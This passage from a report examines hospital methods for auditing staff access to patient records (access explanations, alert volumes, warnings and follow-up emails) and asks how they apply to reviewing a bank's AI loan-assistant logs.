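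In a week of CareWeb data covering about 12,000 users and 124,000 patients, simple links, such as an appointment with the doctor who opened the record, explained 90% of accesses. But most of these were repeats, which the software explained by the same person having opened the same record before. Appointments, visits and documents explained just 11% of the accesses in which an employee opened a patient's record for the first time. The hospital's appointment data named the doctor but not the nurses and technicians who worked with the doctor.

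To fill this gap, the researchers used six days of the log to find groups of employees who tended to open the same patients' records. With these groups, the software explained over 94% of all accesses on the seventh day.

Michigan averaged about 640,000 accesses a day, so the remaining 6% would be nearly 39,000 unexplained accesses a day. A team that reviewed 50 a day would need more than two years to get through one day's worth. Many of the unexplained accesses came from staff who work all over the hospital, such as nurses who help with intravenous drips.

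The software also explained some accesses that it shouldn't have. The researchers mixed the real log with an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random employee with a random patient. With one set of groups, about 93% of the first accesses it explained were real. That fell to 66% after they added data on lab tests, medications and X-rays. Real snoopers are probably harder to detect than random pairs because they often look up colleagues and neighbours, whose records they may have a believable reason to open.

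Treating repeat accesses as explained is particularly risky. In a study of snooping at another hospital, staff who had received no warning committed 326 repeat violations, and 313 of these involved a patient whose record the same employee had already opened improperly. Michigan's rule would have marked all 313 as explained. Under a safer rule, a repeat access would count as explained only if the first access had its own explanation.

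### More alerts than anyone can review

Another approach is to flag accesses that fit a known pattern of snooping. Yan and colleagues studied 56 working days at Vanderbilt in 2017, when staff made about 192,000 accesses a day. The medical center's rules checked for personal connections between the employee and the patient.

| Connection between employee and patient | Average alerts a day |
|---|---|
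| Same last name | 197 |
| Homes within half a mile of each other | 140 |
| Same department | 29 |
| Same address | 11 |
| A combination of last name, address and distance | 84 |

These rules flagged about 461 accesses a day, or one in 400. The researchers note that most alerts in such systems are false, as one would expect when so many people share a last name. They don't report how many of Vanderbilt's alerts were real, or how much snooping the rules missed. An employee who looked up a former partner who had a different last name and lived across town would not have triggered any of the rules.

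The researchers modelled an audit team that could review 30, 50 or 70 alerts a day. If the team picked 50 at random, a snooper who triggered an alert would have an 89% chance of going unnoticed.

Using explanations to filter alerts might make the list manageable. If appointments and working groups could explain 94% of Vanderbilt's alerts, only about 28 a day would remain. That may be optimistic, because the 94% figure comes from a different hospital and covers all accesses, not just suspicious ones.

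Published research gives little idea of how well these methods would work in practice. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) finds that early studies had no validated measures of success, covered single healthcare providers and relied on logs that lacked context. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* reports that researchers have rarely tested detectors on real audit logs. A hospital should therefore be sceptical of a vendor's detection rate until it has tried the product on its own log and counted the false alarms.

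### Warning people that someone may check

A hospital that can't review every alert can still discourage snooping by warning people. Yan and colleagues treat this as a game between an auditor and a snooper who knows the odds. For an employee with the same last name as the patient, they assume that an unreviewed access is worth 400 points to the snooper and a reviewed one costs 2,000. If the auditor reviews a share p of accesses, snooping stops paying when

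```
p × 2,000 ≥ (1 - p) × 400
        p ≥ 1/6
```

In a simplified version of the game, these values apply to all 461 alerts and the auditor can review 50 of them, or 11%. At that rate, snoopers still expect to gain. The hospital could show a warning for 300 of the alerts, chosen at random as they arise, and take all 50 reviews from those. Anyone who sees the warning then faces a one-in-six chance of a review and has nothing to gain by continuing. The warnings would stop about 65% of snoopers before they opened the record. Without warnings, all of them would open it and the auditor would catch 11%.

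A snooper could keep trying until no warning appeared. To discourage this, the researchers set aside a few reviews for people who back out and then try again.

The full model adjusts the odds throughout the day. In simulations on Vanderbilt's data, it performed better than auditing without warnings, but these results depend on the assumed points, and real snoopers may act on impulse. Warnings can also interfere with care. In Vanderbilt's logs, people who saw a warning abandoned the access 18.6% of the time. At that rate, 300 warnings a day would lead to about 56 abandoned accesses, some of which may have been needed to treat a patient.

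A warning after the event avoids this problem. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial involving 444 employees of a large academic medical center whose monitoring system had flagged them for opening records improperly between January and July 2018. The center emailed 219 of them on the night they were flagged to say it had noticed the access. It didn't contact the other 225 or discipline anyone until the trial ended.

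Only 4 of the employees who received the email (2%) did it again during the trial, compared with 90 of those who didn't (40%). But the study covered only one hospital, and one of its authors worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The paper also calls the trial nonrandomised, although it describes choosing the recipients at random. The emails cost almost nothing, so they would be worth sending even if the true effect were half as large.

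### What carries over to AI logs

The bank's AI log grows by 200,000 events a day, close to the 192,000 daily accesses at Vanderbilt, and the bank is just as unlikely to have enough reviewers. Its reviews would also take longer, because a hospital reviewer can often clear an alert by finding an appointment, while someone checking a loan recommendation has to compare the form, the prompt and the policy. Reviewing 50 applications at ten minutes each would take more than eight hours and cover 0.5% of the day's total. Before the bank sets its alert thresholds, it should therefore work out how many cases its staff can review. Otherwise, like Memorial, it may have evidence of a problem for a year without anyone reading it.

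Hospital methods work best on the bank's access log, the record of who opened which prompts and answers. The bank could use software like Michigan's to match each access to a complaint or another reason, instead of leaving that to the auditor. If the software found no match, it could email the reader that evening and alert the auditor. Investigators might open only a few dozen applications a day, so the auditor could follow up on every unmatched access instead of a sample.

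AI agents can give reasons for opening a file more easily than busy nurses can, because the harness can automatically record the task that led an agent to open a customer's file. As with the harness's other records, the bank should check these reasons against an independent list, such as the register of new applications.

Free text is a much bigger problem in AI logs than in healthcare access logs. Michigan could give researchers a week of its access log after replacing patient and user identifiers with codes and removing other health information. Chats are much harder to redact, as OpenAI's unusable first attempt in the New York Times case showed. A prompt can identify someone without containing a name. If a loan applicant writes that she is the only midwife in a village of 2,000 people and has been off work since a hip operation, her neighbours would recognise her.

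Even a hospital's access log can expose private details about patients when staff type their reasons for emergency access into a free-text box. A doctor might write "overdose, found by husband", which reveals more than the rest of the entry. The bank could offer its investigators a short list of reasons, with an optional comment that the software encrypts along with the prompts.

The biggest difference is that a hospital's access log is separate from the patient records, while the bank's AI log contains the sensitive material itself. Hospital reviewers can do much of their work without seeing a diagnosis. But a reviewer checking whether the loan assistant used the right income has to read the applicant's financial information, so someone else must check that reviewer's access too.
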